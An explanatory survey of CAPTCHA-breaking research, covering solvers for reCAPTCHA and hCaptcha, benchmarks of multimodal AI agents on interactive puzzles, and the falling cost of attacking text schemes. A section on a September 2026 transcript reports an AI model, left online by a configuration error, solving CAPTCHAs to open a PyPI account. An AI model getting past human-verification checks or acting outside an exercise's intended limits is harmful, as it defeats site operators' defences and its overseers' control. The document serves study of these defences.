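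When Hossen and colleagues ran their solver through a more common tool for controlling a browser, its success rate fell from 83% to 32%, although the computer and network address stayed the same. Google blocked 12 of the 100 attempts outright and rejected many answers that were probably correct. If the researchers had used only this tool, they would have reported a much weaker break, even though their program recognized the images just as well.

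*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports a 100% success rate, but it counts a session as a success if the program eventually gets through, however many challenges that takes. The program got through all 100 of its sessions on Google's demonstration page, using a different network address each time. One session took 91 challenges. The program could also skip objects it had not learned to recognise. When it kept the same address, it got stuck in the 21st session, and the researchers stopped it after about 200 challenges.

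"Breaking reCAPTCHAv2" compares its 100% with 68% to 71% in earlier work, but those figures are for challenges, not sessions. It also omits the 83.25% that Hossen and colleagues had reached.

More usefully, the number of challenges changed with the information available to Google. The last column is one divided by the average number of challenges needed to pass.

| Who answered | Median challenges per pass | Average | Passes per challenge |
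|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no pointer movement or browsing history | 13 | 19.2 | 5% |
| Program, with pointer movement | 5 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Program, with pointer movement and a real user's history and cookies | 2 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Person, in the same browser with history and cookies | 2 | 3.5 | 29% |

The program used the same image models throughout, so most of the increase from 5% to 37% must come from Google's trust in the browser. The human result of 29% makes this even clearer, because people recognise crosswalks far more often than that. This person was using a browser controlled by software, and Google required at least two challenges in every session.

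Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the program and the person. However, they tested only one person, and a non-significant result does not show that the two were equally good.

None of these percentages is directly comparable to Google's 99.8% for reading distorted text, which came from stored images with no risk analysis. A success rate per session overstates how well a solver recognizes pictures because it includes retries, while a rate per challenge can understate it because Google may reject a correct answer.

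### People and programs compared

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid participants solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared the results with the best published figures for programs.

| Test | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
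| reCAPTCHA v2 grid | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha grid | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The researchers conclude that programs can beat people on both speed and accuracy, but they did not run any programs themselves. They took the checkbox figures for programs from the 2016 attack, and the reCAPTCHA grid figures from Hossen and colleagues' results on the easier kind of grid. The 98% for hCaptcha comes from a test of Microsoft's labelling service on 100 challenges. The human participants saw later versions than the programs did, and those may have been harder.

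The 71% to 85% figure for the checkbox matches the share of participants whom Google let through without a grid, at its strict and lenient settings respectively. It measures how often Google accepted people as human, not how accurately they solved the CAPTCHA.

People did better in a 13-month field study reported in *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023). More than 3,600 people, mostly students, faced reCAPTCHA v2 when they opened an account or recovered a password at a school of computer science. They solved the grids with 93% accuracy in an average of 10.4 seconds. They were young, used to computers and had a real reason to get in, so they probably outperformed the average visitor.

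On reCAPTCHA's grid, the 2020 solver did slightly better than paid participants and clearly worse than students. On hCaptcha, the program beat people by a wide enough margin that a better group might not have matched it.

### The operators' case

Google and hCaptcha can reply that the grid is only one of several signals, so a program that solves it may still be rejected. For Google, the evidence for this has grown stronger over time. In a 2016 paper, Sivakorn and colleagues found that neither strange pointer movements nor an obvious sign of browser automation made any difference. A few years later, Hossen and colleagues' success rate fell by more than half when they used a common automation tool. By 2024, pointer movement seemed to matter too.

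But the automated solvers in these studies still usually succeeded. In their main experiment, Hossen and colleagues passed 83% of challenges without disguising the browser or keeping cookies. On most days, Google let them start more than 800 challenges on one site from one ordinary network address, which would mean over 650 passes a day at their usual success rate. The security level that a site's owner can choose made no clear difference, with success rates of 78% to 84% in samples of 50. The free models that passed 92.6% of reCAPTCHA sessions in 2026 also had no browsing history.

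hCaptcha made a more specific reply. Its security team told Hossen and Hei that the system would have been fairly sure their traffic was automated, and that they would never have seen its countermeasures. It is true that outsiders can't observe everything an operator does, and hCaptcha deliberately avoids revealing what it has detected. But Hossen and Hei had also put hCaptcha on a website of their own, which asked hCaptcha to confirm each pass before it opened an account. Their program opened 369 accounts in 400 attempts at the default setting, and 354 in 400 at a harder one. Whatever hCaptcha suspected, it told the website to let the program in.

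The team also said that websites earn nothing for traffic that hCaptcha marks as automated. Yet the researchers' account showed a payment of 0.0717 tokens of hCaptcha's digital currency for challenges their program had solved. This suggests that hCaptcha mistook at least some of the program's answers for human ones.

Google could settle much of this with its records. The researchers who ran the field study asked the company for large-scale data on reCAPTCHA v2, but its legal team refused.

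Even if risk analysis works well, it does little to make the grid itself more effective. Google shows the grid to visitors it is unsure about, so the grid has to separate people from programs within that group. It cannot do this once programs pass as often as people. The grid can still delay a program by about 20 seconds, but it equally delays a person who has deleted their cookies.

### Why the grid has stayed in use

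Most visitors never see the grid. In the field study, about 80% of sessions ended once the visitor ticked the checkbox, and the average session took 3.5 seconds, compared with almost ten for distorted text in 2010. Operators can therefore keep a weak and unpopular test without troubling most of their visitors. Of the people surveyed, 40% found the grid annoying, but fewer than 10% found the checkbox annoying.

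reCAPTCHA v3, released in October 2018, uses risk analysis to give each visitor a score, but a site that refused everyone with a low score would lock out some real people. Plesner and colleagues point out that sites often send low-scoring visitors to the v2 grid instead.

Google had little reason to abandon pictures after the 2016 break, because it could change what they showed. The labelling services that had done well on food and pets did poorly on street scenes. A 19% success rate still counts as a break by most thresholds, but an attacker who wanted reliable answers had to build a new solver.

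Inertia probably also keeps sites on reCAPTCHA. It was on more than 13 million websites in 2023, and Searles and colleagues found it on 68 of 200 leading sites. Cloudflare switched from reCAPTCHA to another picture grid, which researchers broke within about a year.

"Dazed & Confused," the field study, argues that reCAPTCHA v2 offers no real security and exists to collect tracking data and free picture labels, and that websites should stop using it. It estimates that reCAPTCHA v2's cookies could have been worth $888 billion to Google, multiplying 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the value of a cookie over its whole life. This calculation assumes that every session created a new cookie. Because the same people come back repeatedly, the true value must be far lower, and the estimate is poor evidence of what Google intended.

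The labels have value, and hCaptcha's business openly depends on them. An operator therefore has a reason to keep showing pictures after programs can recognise them, but also to detect those programs, because customers pay for human answers.

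## Interactive puzzles against multimodal models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 software could already solve the main picture grids cheaply, but a fully automated solving service failed every attempt at FunCaptcha, Arkose Labs' puzzle test. In May 2025 the best general AI model solved 40% of a varied set of such puzzles. By February 2026 newer models were solving some of the same types 80% to 100% of the time, and researchers were designing replacements.

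### The puzzles and the new attacker

In the simplest interactive puzzles, the visitor drags a slider until a piece fits its gap, or rotates an object until it matches a picture. In others, the visitor picks the odd one out from several shapes, or adds up the numbers on some dice. Longer puzzles need several actions in a row, such as clicking scattered icons in a given order, or finding two squares of a bingo card that complete a line when swapped.

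Researchers had trained most earlier solvers for one CAPTCHA scheme, but a general multimodal model can attempt a puzzle it has never seen. A program such as Browser Use sends the model a screenshot of the page and a list of its clickable items. The model writes its next action, such as a click at one point or a drag between two. The program performs that action in a real browser and sends a new screenshot, repeating the process until the model submits an answer.

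The model needs very little instruction. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a web address, told them to solve as many challenges as they could, and said they might need to click some buttons.

### Scores from May 2025 to February 2026

| Date | Benchmark | Puzzles | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *Open CaptchaWorld* | 20 types | o3, 40.0% | 93.3% |
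| December 2025 | *COGNITION* | 18 of the same types | GPT-5, 60.7% | not given |
| February 2026 | *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | 27 new types | GPT-5.2, 5.9% | 98.8% |

*Open CaptchaWorld* contains 225 puzzles. Luo and colleagues could not collect commercial CAPTCHAs, so they used pictures drawn by designers or generated by GPT-4o, and borrowed ideas from Google and Arkose Labs. *COGNITION*, which reused the puzzles, calls the tasks "real-world", although they only resemble commercial CAPTCHAs.

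Luo and colleagues tested nine models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 40%, followed by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25% each. Each agent attempted one puzzle of each type, so 40% probably means eight puzzles out of 20, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 64%. A separate list of results shows o3 solving only seven types.

Later in 2025, Teoh and colleagues presented Halligan, a solver that uses a vision-language model to plan its actions in a browser. According to *COGNITION*, it achieved high success rates on widely deployed schemes, and its makers tested it on live sites as well as in a closed setting. This makes Halligan better evidence about real websites than a benchmark of specially made puzzles. But Halligan is a system built around a model, so its results don't show what a model can do by itself.

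*COGNITION* tested seven models by themselves, giving each the picture and instruction from 378 challenges and asking for the answer as text, such as a pair of coordinates. The models averaged 42.3% with the original instructions and only 43.4% with instructions rewritten to spell out the steps, so they had mostly understood the tasks already.

GPT-5's 60.7% is well above o3's 40%, but the newer test was easier. The models did not have to operate a web page, and *COGNITION* left out the slider puzzle and a puzzle that required holding down a button. No model had solved the slider puzzle in May, and only one had solved the button puzzle.

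*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on some of the older puzzles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every animal-selection challenge. Models solved 80% to 90% of the bingo puzzles, although another passage in the paper gives a figure above 90%. The low scores in the last row of the table are for new puzzles that the group designed to defeat these models.

### Which puzzles fell first

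Because *COGNITION* reused the puzzles from *Open CaptchaWorld*, it is possible to follow individual types from one benchmark to the next.

| Puzzle | What the visitor does | Models that solved it in May 2025 | Average success rate in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Animal | Picks out a named animal | 9 of 9 | above 60% |
| Object Match | Matches the objects shown | 6 of 9 | above 60% |
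| Bingo | Swaps two squares to complete a line | 2 of 9 | above 60% |
| Path Finder | Follows a path | 2 of 9 | above 60% |
| Patch Select | Picks every square that contains an object | 3 of 9 | below 20% |
| Rotation Match | Turns an object to match a picture | 1 of 9 | below 20% |
| Click Order | Clicks icons in a given order | 0 of 9 | below 20% |
| Place Dot | Marks the end of a car's path | 0 of 9 | below 20% |
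| Dice Count | Adds up the dice | 0 of 9 | below 20% |

Multimodal models solved recognition puzzles first, along with puzzles they could reduce to a few discrete choices. In a bingo puzzle, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 took a screenshot, wrote out the card row by row, listed the possible swaps and clicked the two squares whose swap completed a line. It could check each step before starting the next.

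Exact positions were harder. In tile puzzles, a click anywhere inside the correct tile works, but Place Dot accepts only a small area. In one attempt, GPT-5 sensibly described how to follow the path, then chose a point more than 700 pixels from the end. In Click Order, it usually had the right sequence but missed icons by 40 to 300 pixels.

These errors compound, as they did with letters in distorted text. GPT-5 solved 10% of the Click Order puzzles. If a puzzle has four icons and the errors are independent, the model clicked each icon correctly 56% of the time. At 90% per icon, it would solve 66% of the puzzles, so a model can go from failing most puzzles of this kind to solving most of them without improving dramatically.

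Counting has a similar weakness, since one misread die makes the total wrong. GPT-5 answered 92 for a picture whose dice added up to 69. It added its subtotals correctly, so the mistakes came earlier, probably from counting the sides of dice as well as their tops. It overestimated the total in all four failures that *COGNITION* examined.

Patch Select is a partial exception to this pattern. GPT-5 solved only 30% of its puzzles, which are much like reCAPTCHA's divided pictures, whereas a specialised object detector solved more than 80% of reCAPTCHA's grids in 2020. A general model had therefore not yet caught up with older, specially trained software on every task. GPT-5's score fell to zero when *COGNITION* first showed it two solved examples. In the four failures examined, the model described the street festival in an example picture instead of the picture it was supposed to search.

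### How hard the hard puzzles were

*COGNITION* treats a puzzle type as broken if models solve more than 40% of challenges on average. Most authors have used much lower thresholds, from 0.01% to 5%. By those thresholds, GPT-5 had already broken four of the six types that *COGNITION* calls hard. It solved 30% of Patch Select challenges, 20% of those that involve finding the largest area, 15% of Place Dot and 10% of Click Order.

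It solved no dice or rotation puzzles in the same test, but with about 20 challenges of each type, this shows only that its true success rate was probably below 14%. After seeing two solved examples, GPT-5 got half of the rotation puzzles right.

In another experiment, the model could make up to three attempts and review its earlier ones, but it was told only whether each had passed or failed. Under these conditions, GPT-5 passed the dice test in one of five rounds, which meant it had solved each of the six hard types at least once.

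*COGNITION* also argues that its results put a limit on what agents can do, because no tool can help a model that can't identify the right answer. This seems doubtful, since a model that can run code could solve a puzzle about the largest area by measuring the areas instead of judging them by eye.

*COGNITION* recommends puzzles that require both counting and exact placement. It changed Select Animal so that visitors must click every visible eye of the animal, to within 15 pixels. An animal in profile shows only one eye, but models often also clicked where the second would be. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had each solved more than 90% of the original puzzles, solved none of the new ones.

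*COGNITION* describes this as reducing the best models' success rate to 0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.3% and an open model, Qwen3-VL, solved 20%. An attacker can choose the model that does best, so the redesigned puzzle was broken by most definitions as soon as it appeared. *COGNITION* argues that people would solve it easily because pointing at eyes comes naturally. That is plausible, though 15 pixels is a small target on a phone.

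### The 27 new families

Liu and colleagues designed 27 families of puzzles, 25 of which a script can generate in unlimited numbers together with the answers. Some depend on mirrors, shadows or folded boxes. Others involve counting holes, assembling a jigsaw, or noticing something visible only while the picture moves.

The best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.0%, and the other three models scored about 1%. People solved 98.8%, in an average of 31 seconds.

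The group had selected the puzzles to produce a result like this. It kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of 20 trial puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a smaller sample. That is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but the low scores do not show that puzzles of these kinds are hard for models in general, because the group kept only families that one model mostly failed and then tested them on models from the same period.

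The samples for individual families are also small. GPT-5.2's scores are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that it was tested on only five puzzles per family, or 135 in total. Its overall success rate of 5.9% would then mean eight solved puzzles, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 11%. It solved two of its five colour-counting puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of five static jigsaws.

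At least one model solved at least one puzzle in 16 of the 27 families. No model solved any in the other 11, which include hole counting, subway paths, recovering a trajectory and following an object over time. The six models together seem to have made about 90 attempts at each of these 11 families, enough to suggest an overall success rate below roughly 3%, but too few to show that it is below 1%.

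The agents may have failed on moving puzzles partly because they received the page as a screenshot at each step. A shape that appears only while dots are moving might not have been visible in any single image, though Gemini 3 Pro did solve one of 20 puzzles in the Structure From Motion family. An attacker who supplied video might do better, which would mean the puzzle tests the agent's input format as much as its model.

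None of the three benchmark studies trained a model on its puzzles, although an attacker could. *COGNITION* warns that fixed designs eventually become vulnerable to such training. Generating new puzzles by script stops an attacker from memorising answers, but anyone who obtained or imitated the script could generate unlimited labelled examples. Researchers had the same advantage against EZ-Gimpy in 2002, when its code was public.

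### Human intuition and agent planning

Liu and colleagues attribute their results to a "Cognitive Gap" between people, who grasp certain puzzles at once and act, and agents, which divide the task into too many steps, lose track of what they have seen or choose the wrong action. Their explanation implies that designers should look for tasks that are easy to solve by intuition but hard to solve by planning, instead of making existing puzzles more complicated.

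The idea goes back to *Open CaptchaWorld*, by several of the same researchers, which asked people and models how many steps a puzzle required. For clicking icons in order, a person counted three and o3 counted five, because o3 listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. The comparison is loose because either the two saw different pictures or o3 misread its own. The person's account names a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, while o3's names a light bulb, a ball, a briefcase and a globe. A model may also describe a task differently from how it carries it out.

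The newer paper offers more direct evidence. In one jigsaw puzzle, an agent looked at the right area but never dragged a piece, and pressed submit at the sixth step. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its success rate only a little in absolute terms, from 0.6% with minimal reasoning to 3.2% with the most, or from about three puzzles to 17 out of 519.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents don't fail for lack of reasoning. The result is still a fivefold improvement and crosses the 1% threshold. The agent program also mattered. On the 135-puzzle subset, Claude Opus 4.5 solved none with one program, two with another and six with a third.

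They also point out that success on older puzzles was related to how many steps an agent took and how much it reasoned, but success on the new ones was related to neither. However, nearly every family has a score close to zero, so the scores hardly vary and any such correlation would be hard to detect.

A more serious problem is that the group gave the same explanation in 2025, when it listed overthinking among the reasons agents failed its first set of puzzles. Nine months later, agents were solving some of those puzzles by planning them out in detail. The new puzzle families may last longer because they avoid tasks that divide into easily checked steps. But the jigsaws that Claude Opus 4.5 solved suggest that some of the gap came from ordinary mistakes in operating a web page, which developers have good reason to fix for agents that book flights or fill in forms.

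### The transcript of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released the transcript of a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The exercise was supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. CAPTCHAs delayed Mythos 5 for a long time, even though it was newer than any model in the benchmarks and so capable that Anthropic restricted access to it.

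The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). The data scientist Colin Fraser said that attempts to solve CAPTCHAs took up "like 95% of the transcript" (Dellinger, 2026, *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*). This looks like an exaggeration. A TechCrunch extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) lists three long stretches, which together make up a little over a quarter of the total: pages 45 to 140, pages 480 to 505, and a later one of about 150 pages. Anthropic's timeline also shows the model spending hundreds of actions on finding an e-mail provider and a phone number.

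The hCaptcha puzzles required finding the odd one out. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model spent a long time comparing nearly identical crocodiles and frogs, and looking for the outline of a cat among gorillas. It had easily read another company's distorted-text challenge, and it also got past a slider.

Eventually the model could solve the odd-one-out puzzles, but it took more than two minutes to reason about them. By then the token showing that it had passed had expired, and the server rejected it. The model misdiagnosed the problem and kept checking its answers for errors. Once it answered faster, the server accepted its token and it opened the account.

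Dellinger's headline therefore goes too far, since the model did get past the CAPTCHA. The time limit held it up more than the pictures did, and is a weak defence against a model that can reason less or run faster. Some of the delay was also unnecessary, since according to Fraser the model spent half an hour solving challenges for an e-mail address it had already created.

### The vendor test of October 2026

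A month later, by contrast, hCaptcha let through most of the sessions run by AI agents in a test by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection.

The two findings are compatible because the transcript shows how much work one model needed on one site, while the vendor test counts how many sessions got in. By the vendor's measure, the Mythos 5 run would also be a success. An operator can therefore see a high pass rate even when the attacker faces long delays.

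hCaptcha's risk analysis lets some visitors in with an easy challenge or none at all, so a program may pass only because hCaptcha failed to detect it. An agent using an ordinary browser may look less suspicious than one that writes its own code to contact the server, as Mythos 5 did for part of its run. Neither finding gives a success rate per puzzle for current models.

Roundtable has an interest in the result because its product, Proof of Human, competes with hCaptcha. Its earlier study, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, compared the two along with three other systems. Roundtable also argues for its approach on its research page, *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, claiming that people and language models work under fundamentally different constraints and that larger models will only widen the difference. A test in which puzzles fail and behaviour reveals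 agents supports that argument.

hCaptcha has the opposite interest. In February, hCaptcha (2026) maintained that its puzzles were still effective, in part because they slow attacks down and make them more expensive. The transcript supports this better than the vendor test does. Even so, a delay of many hours for a single account would matter much more to someone who needs thousands of accounts than to someone who needs one.

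### Whether the 2026 puzzles have a lifespan yet

Liu and colleagues presented their 27 families of puzzles as a design that websites could adopt, and tested them on a research platform, so the puzzles have no deployment date. Their lifespan can be measured only from publication, and it depends on the threshold for counting them as broken.

By the 1% standard, the set as a whole was broken when it appeared, because five of the six models scored above 1%. GPT-5.2 scored above 5%, two others about 3%, and two 1.3%.

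The whole set was still unbroken in February 2026, whether the standard is a 50% threshold or parity with people. The scores came from models released by the end of 2025, so they don't show how long the puzzles remained unbroken.

The 2025 puzzles allow only a rough comparison, because they imitate commercial ones and their lifespans are counted from publication, while some of the originals had been in use for longer. All nine models could solve Select Animal when *Open CaptchaWorld* appeared, so it had no lifespan against multimodal models. Two of the nine solved Bingo at least once, and about nine months later the success rate on it had reached 80% to 90%.

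There is little evidence about the newest models. Schneier cited the Mythos 5 transcript alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Several levels require the player to work out unstated rules, and one of Schneier's readers could not get past the fourth. If the reports are right, a current model can solve a long series of varied puzzles that some people find too hard. The reports don't include the number of attempts or the time taken, and the Mythos 5 run shows that a correct answer can fail if it comes after the time limit.

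## The falling cost of breaking a new scheme

In 2004, researchers labelled 2,500 challenges by hand for each text scheme they attacked, and a specialist wrote a segmentation routine for it. By 2018, 500 labelled challenges and a little over two days of computing were usually enough. A general AI model can now attempt a scheme it has never seen with no preparation, though each answer costs more.

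An attacker has to pay once to get a solver working on a new scheme and then again for every attempt. If *F* is the first cost, and *c* and *p* are the cost and success rate of one attempt, as in the break-even formula, then *N* correct answers cost

*F* + *N* × *c*/*p*.

When an operator changes the design, the attacker has to incur *F* again, so a redesign is a good defence only while *F* is large.

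Expert time cost far more than labels, which were never the main part of *F*. At the 2010 price of $1 per thousand answers, 2,500 labels cost $2.50, or $7.50 if three workers read every image. Decaptcha, the 2011 toolkit, took at least a year to build, and its makers still had to choose among its routines for each scheme.

### One program for many text schemes

*Framework for Evaluation of Text Captchas* (2013), by Thomas, Punera and colleagues, mostly at Yahoo, describes a solver that takes less of an expert's time but more work from labellers. The solver has no hand-coded rules for particular distortions. It tries many possible boundaries between letters and keeps the set that gives the most confident reading. To train it, labellers first have to mark the left and right edges of every character in the training images, which comes to 16 marks for an eight-letter challenge.

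Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, in *The End is Nigh* (2014), removed most of that work too. Their program looks for bends in the top and bottom outlines of the text and joins them to make possible cuts. It keeps any piece between two cuts that is about as wide as a letter, and compares it with labelled examples. Most pieces are useless, such as half an "m". The program scores the different sequences of pieces that run from the left edge to the right, then chooses a reading by a vote among them, with weights that depend on their scores. It therefore decides where to cut the text and which letters it contains together, rather than in separate steps.

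A person helped the program only during training. When the program misread a piece between two letters it had read correctly, the person indicated whether it had cut the image in the wrong place or misidentified the letter. These corrections raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on average. The researchers trained the program on well under 1,000 challenges per scheme and used the same settings for every scheme.

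| Scheme | One-step program, 2014 | Earlier attack cited for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2013 version | 55.2% | 51% |
| eBay | 51.4% | 43% |
| CNN | 51.1% | 16% |
| Baidu, 2011 version | 38.7% | 5% |
| Wikipedia | 28.3% | 25% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 version | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 version | 22.3% | not given |
| Yahoo | 5.3% | not given |

The paper's abstract gives 33.3% for reCAPTCHA, which matches neither of the detailed results. The comparison also makes the new program look worse than it should, because the earlier figures for eBay, CNN, Wikipedia and the older Baidu test are Decaptcha's accuracy on only the challenges it attempted. Decaptcha's success rate over all of CNN's challenges was 8%.

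A solver that other researchers had built only for the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA did almost twice as well on it as the general solver, but it could not solve CNN's CAPTCHAs.

Computing time was still a constraint, and early versions of the program needed up to nine hours for a 12-letter challenge. Bursztein and colleagues reduced the time for a Baidu challenge from 246 seconds to 3.9 by discarding unlikely cuts, which lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The fastest version took between two and eight seconds on a laptop, depending on the scheme. The group, which included Google staff, justified publishing partly by arguing that the method was complex and cost more to reproduce than hiring workers.

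In *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas* (2016), Gao, Yan and colleagues used one attack to break all ten text schemes in use on the 20 most popular websites. Its success rates ranged from 5.0% on Yahoo's scheme to 77.2% on reCAPTCHA's digits. In 2008, Yan had doubted that one segmentation attack could ever work on all text CAPTCHAs.

The 2016 program uses a filter to pick out strokes in four directions, then tries combining neighbouring strokes into characters. In one Baidu example, it split the image into 14 strokes and grouped them as "s", "d", "n" and "3", because that grouping had the highest total confidence. It needed 500 labelled challenges per scheme but did not need to clean the image first. On an ordinary desktop computer, it took 3 to 29 seconds per challenge.

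Gao and colleagues also tried using a neural network to recognize the letters. With so few training examples, it did worse on eight of the ten schemes than simple comparison with labelled samples. Google's network had read reCAPTCHA almost perfectly in 2013, but it had been trained on millions of images. To get similar accuracy on a new scheme, an attacker needed a substitute for those images.

### Two substitutes for labelled challenges

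Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, thought that earlier attacks had exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA, so an operator could stop them with slight changes (WGBH, *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say*, 2017). Vicarious responded by building knowledge about shapes into its model before training it. According to Vicarious, most neural networks assume very little about objects, whereas its model treats an object's outline separately from its surface, and the object separately from the background.

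A model with this structure does not have to learn from examples that a striped "A" and a plain one are the same letter. George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017) describes the model as recognising and separating letters in a single process, with no rules specific to CAPTCHAs. It solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA challenges, 64.4% of those from the software maker BotDetect, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's, according to International Business Times' *Captcha Hack*.

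Vicarious's model learned to break reCAPTCHA from five undistorted examples of each character, according to an article on the site GI-Radar, which adds that comparable networks would need training sets 50,000 times larger. Five examples of each of the 26 letters is 130 images, and in principle anyone with a suitable typeface could produce them without labelling a real challenge. But the expert time had gone into building the model. Vicarious first claimed to have such a program in a December 2013 video without technical details, almost four years before it published the method.

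Other researchers generated their training data. A program that can draw challenges in the target's style already has the answers, so it can produce as many labelled images as training requires. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports that solvers trained this way were very accurate but could fail when the real images differed slightly from the generated ones.

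In *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018) addressed the difference between artificial and real challenges in two ways. First, they trained two networks against each other, one to alter the artificial challenges and the other to distinguish them from 500 real ones. They stopped when the second network could identify no more than 5% of the artificial challenges. They then trained a solver on 200,000 artificial challenges and trained it further on the same 500 real ones to correct errors caused by the remaining differences.

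The final round greatly raised the success rate on some schemes, from 7% to 78% on Wikipedia's and from 4.7% to 44% on that of the Chinese site Weibo. Across the 11 schemes then in use on leading websites, the finished solvers' success rates ranged from 3% on Google's to 92% on Sohu's, and each solver took less than a twentieth of a second per challenge. These rates may be slightly high, because the test included only images on which three human readers agreed.

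One person needed at most two hours to collect the 500 challenges and less than two to label them. The imitation took about two days to train and the solver another five hours on a server with four graphics processors, for a total of about 212 processor-hours. If a processor rents for a dollar an hour, the computing costs $212, and the solver has to produce about 424,000 correct answers to match the cost of paying people 50 cents per thousand. The $10,000 program in Motoyama and colleagues' example needed 20 million.

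### One solver for thousands of websites

Someone who wants to reach many small websites may not bother to adapt a solver. *The Matter of Captchas* (Ousat, Schafir and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who tries stolen passwords on one site after another and meets an unfamiliar text CAPTCHA at each. It examines 14 solvers that anyone can download. Most did well on the scheme they were trained for but failed on others, even simple ones.

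An object detector did better. It finds and names each character as an object, so it needs no separate segmentation step and can read text of any length. Its training images must be labeled with the position of every character. That labeling took the most work in the 2013 method, but here a program drew the challenges and recorded the positions automatically.

The researchers built the detector into an ordinary web scanner and found more than 3,000 websites with text CAPTCHAs that it might be able to solve. It solved about 20% of the challenges on the first attempt. They also report an 80% success rate on 13 schemes the detector had not seen in training, but that figure seems to allow repeated guesses, with an average of 2.1 attempts on eight of the schemes.

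A 20% success rate is well below Ye and colleagues' results, but the attacker pays nothing extra for each new scheme. Even a solver that cost $10,000 to develop would cost only about $3 per site if used on 3,000 sites. Small sites can no longer rely on being too obscure to attack individually. More than 30% of the vulnerable CAPTCHAs were on sites in fields such as government, finance and health.

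### Paying by the answer

General multimodal models remove almost all of *F*, since the attacker needs no labels and no training. The expense moves to *c*.

*COGNITION* estimated the cost of a correct answer from GPT-5 by multiplying the price of the text the model reads and writes per attempt by the average number of attempts needed. For the easier kinds of puzzle, a correct answer cost less than 10 cents and took tens of seconds. For the six hardest kinds, it cost 10 to 100 times as much. When shown two solved examples, the model took two to three times as long on those six, averaging 43 seconds per attempt overall and more than 90 seconds on puzzles that required adding up dice.

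*COGNITION* compares these costs with a human price of 0.5 to 2 cents, which is higher than most recent prices for solving services. At $1 per thousand, a human answer costs a tenth of a cent. GPT-5's listed price was one cent per 1,000 output tokens (short pieces of text), so a tenth of a cent buys 100 tokens. A model that reasons step by step about a picture can easily write more than that. The same money buys about 1,100 tokens from Qwen3-VL, an open model, before counting the cost of reading the image.

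Specialised systems built around commercial models are also expensive. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that Halligan, which solved 60.7% of challenges from 26 families, took a median of 21.8 seconds and cost 2.4 cents per solution. That is $24 per thousand, at least six times the $1 to $4 that people charge.

An attacker who runs a smaller model on their own computer avoids these fees. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used only free, lightweight models against reCAPTCHA v2 to show that an attacker doesn't need the most advanced ones. Such models build on CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text to judge how well any picture matches any phrase, so the attacker benefits from that training without paying for it.

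### A solver that labels its own examples

Salman and Bicakci's system, published in September 2026, uses a general model to train a faster one. It pairs an image classifier with an open model of 7 billion parameters. The classifier processes each picture in a reCAPTCHA grid first, which takes 4 milliseconds. If it is less than 70% confident, or was never trained on the object, the system passes the picture to the general model, which takes 225 milliseconds. Only 30% of pictures in the test needed the second step.

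The combined system named 85.4% of pictures correctly across 16 categories, compared with 75.5% for the classifier alone and 80.5% for the general model alone. At that accuracy per picture, it would pass only 24% of challenges that required nine correct names, assuming independent errors. On Google's live demonstration page, it solved 181 of 206 puzzles (87.9%) at the first attempt and got through all 100 sessions. As with hCaptcha, misnaming a picture that doesn't show the target usually does no harm in a live puzzle.

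Each answer from the general model can also serve as a training label for the classifier. One puzzle typically contains three to five pictures of the target object. Salman and Bicakci retrained the classifier on small numbers of such pictures for three objects it could not yet recognize.

| New object | Recognised after 5 pictures (about one puzzle) | Best result | Accuracy on the old objects after 5 pictures (83.1% before) |
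|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 86% | 98%, with 23 pictures | 76.3% |
| Tractor | 74% | 88%, with 15 pictures | 75.9% |
| Boat | 48% | about 48%, with 6 pictures | 65.9% |

Learning a category after one or two encounters worked well for taxis, which look alike, and badly for boats, which range from rowing boats to yachts. Each new object also made the classifier worse at recognizing the earlier ones. The samples were small, with only five test pictures per object in each of ten runs.

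A trained classifier saves about two seconds on a grid of nine unfamiliar pictures, only a small part of the 17.1 seconds that the median live puzzle took from start to finish. The saving matters more to someone who solves many puzzles at once on the same hardware. The live sessions used the original classifier, so they did not test the self-training.

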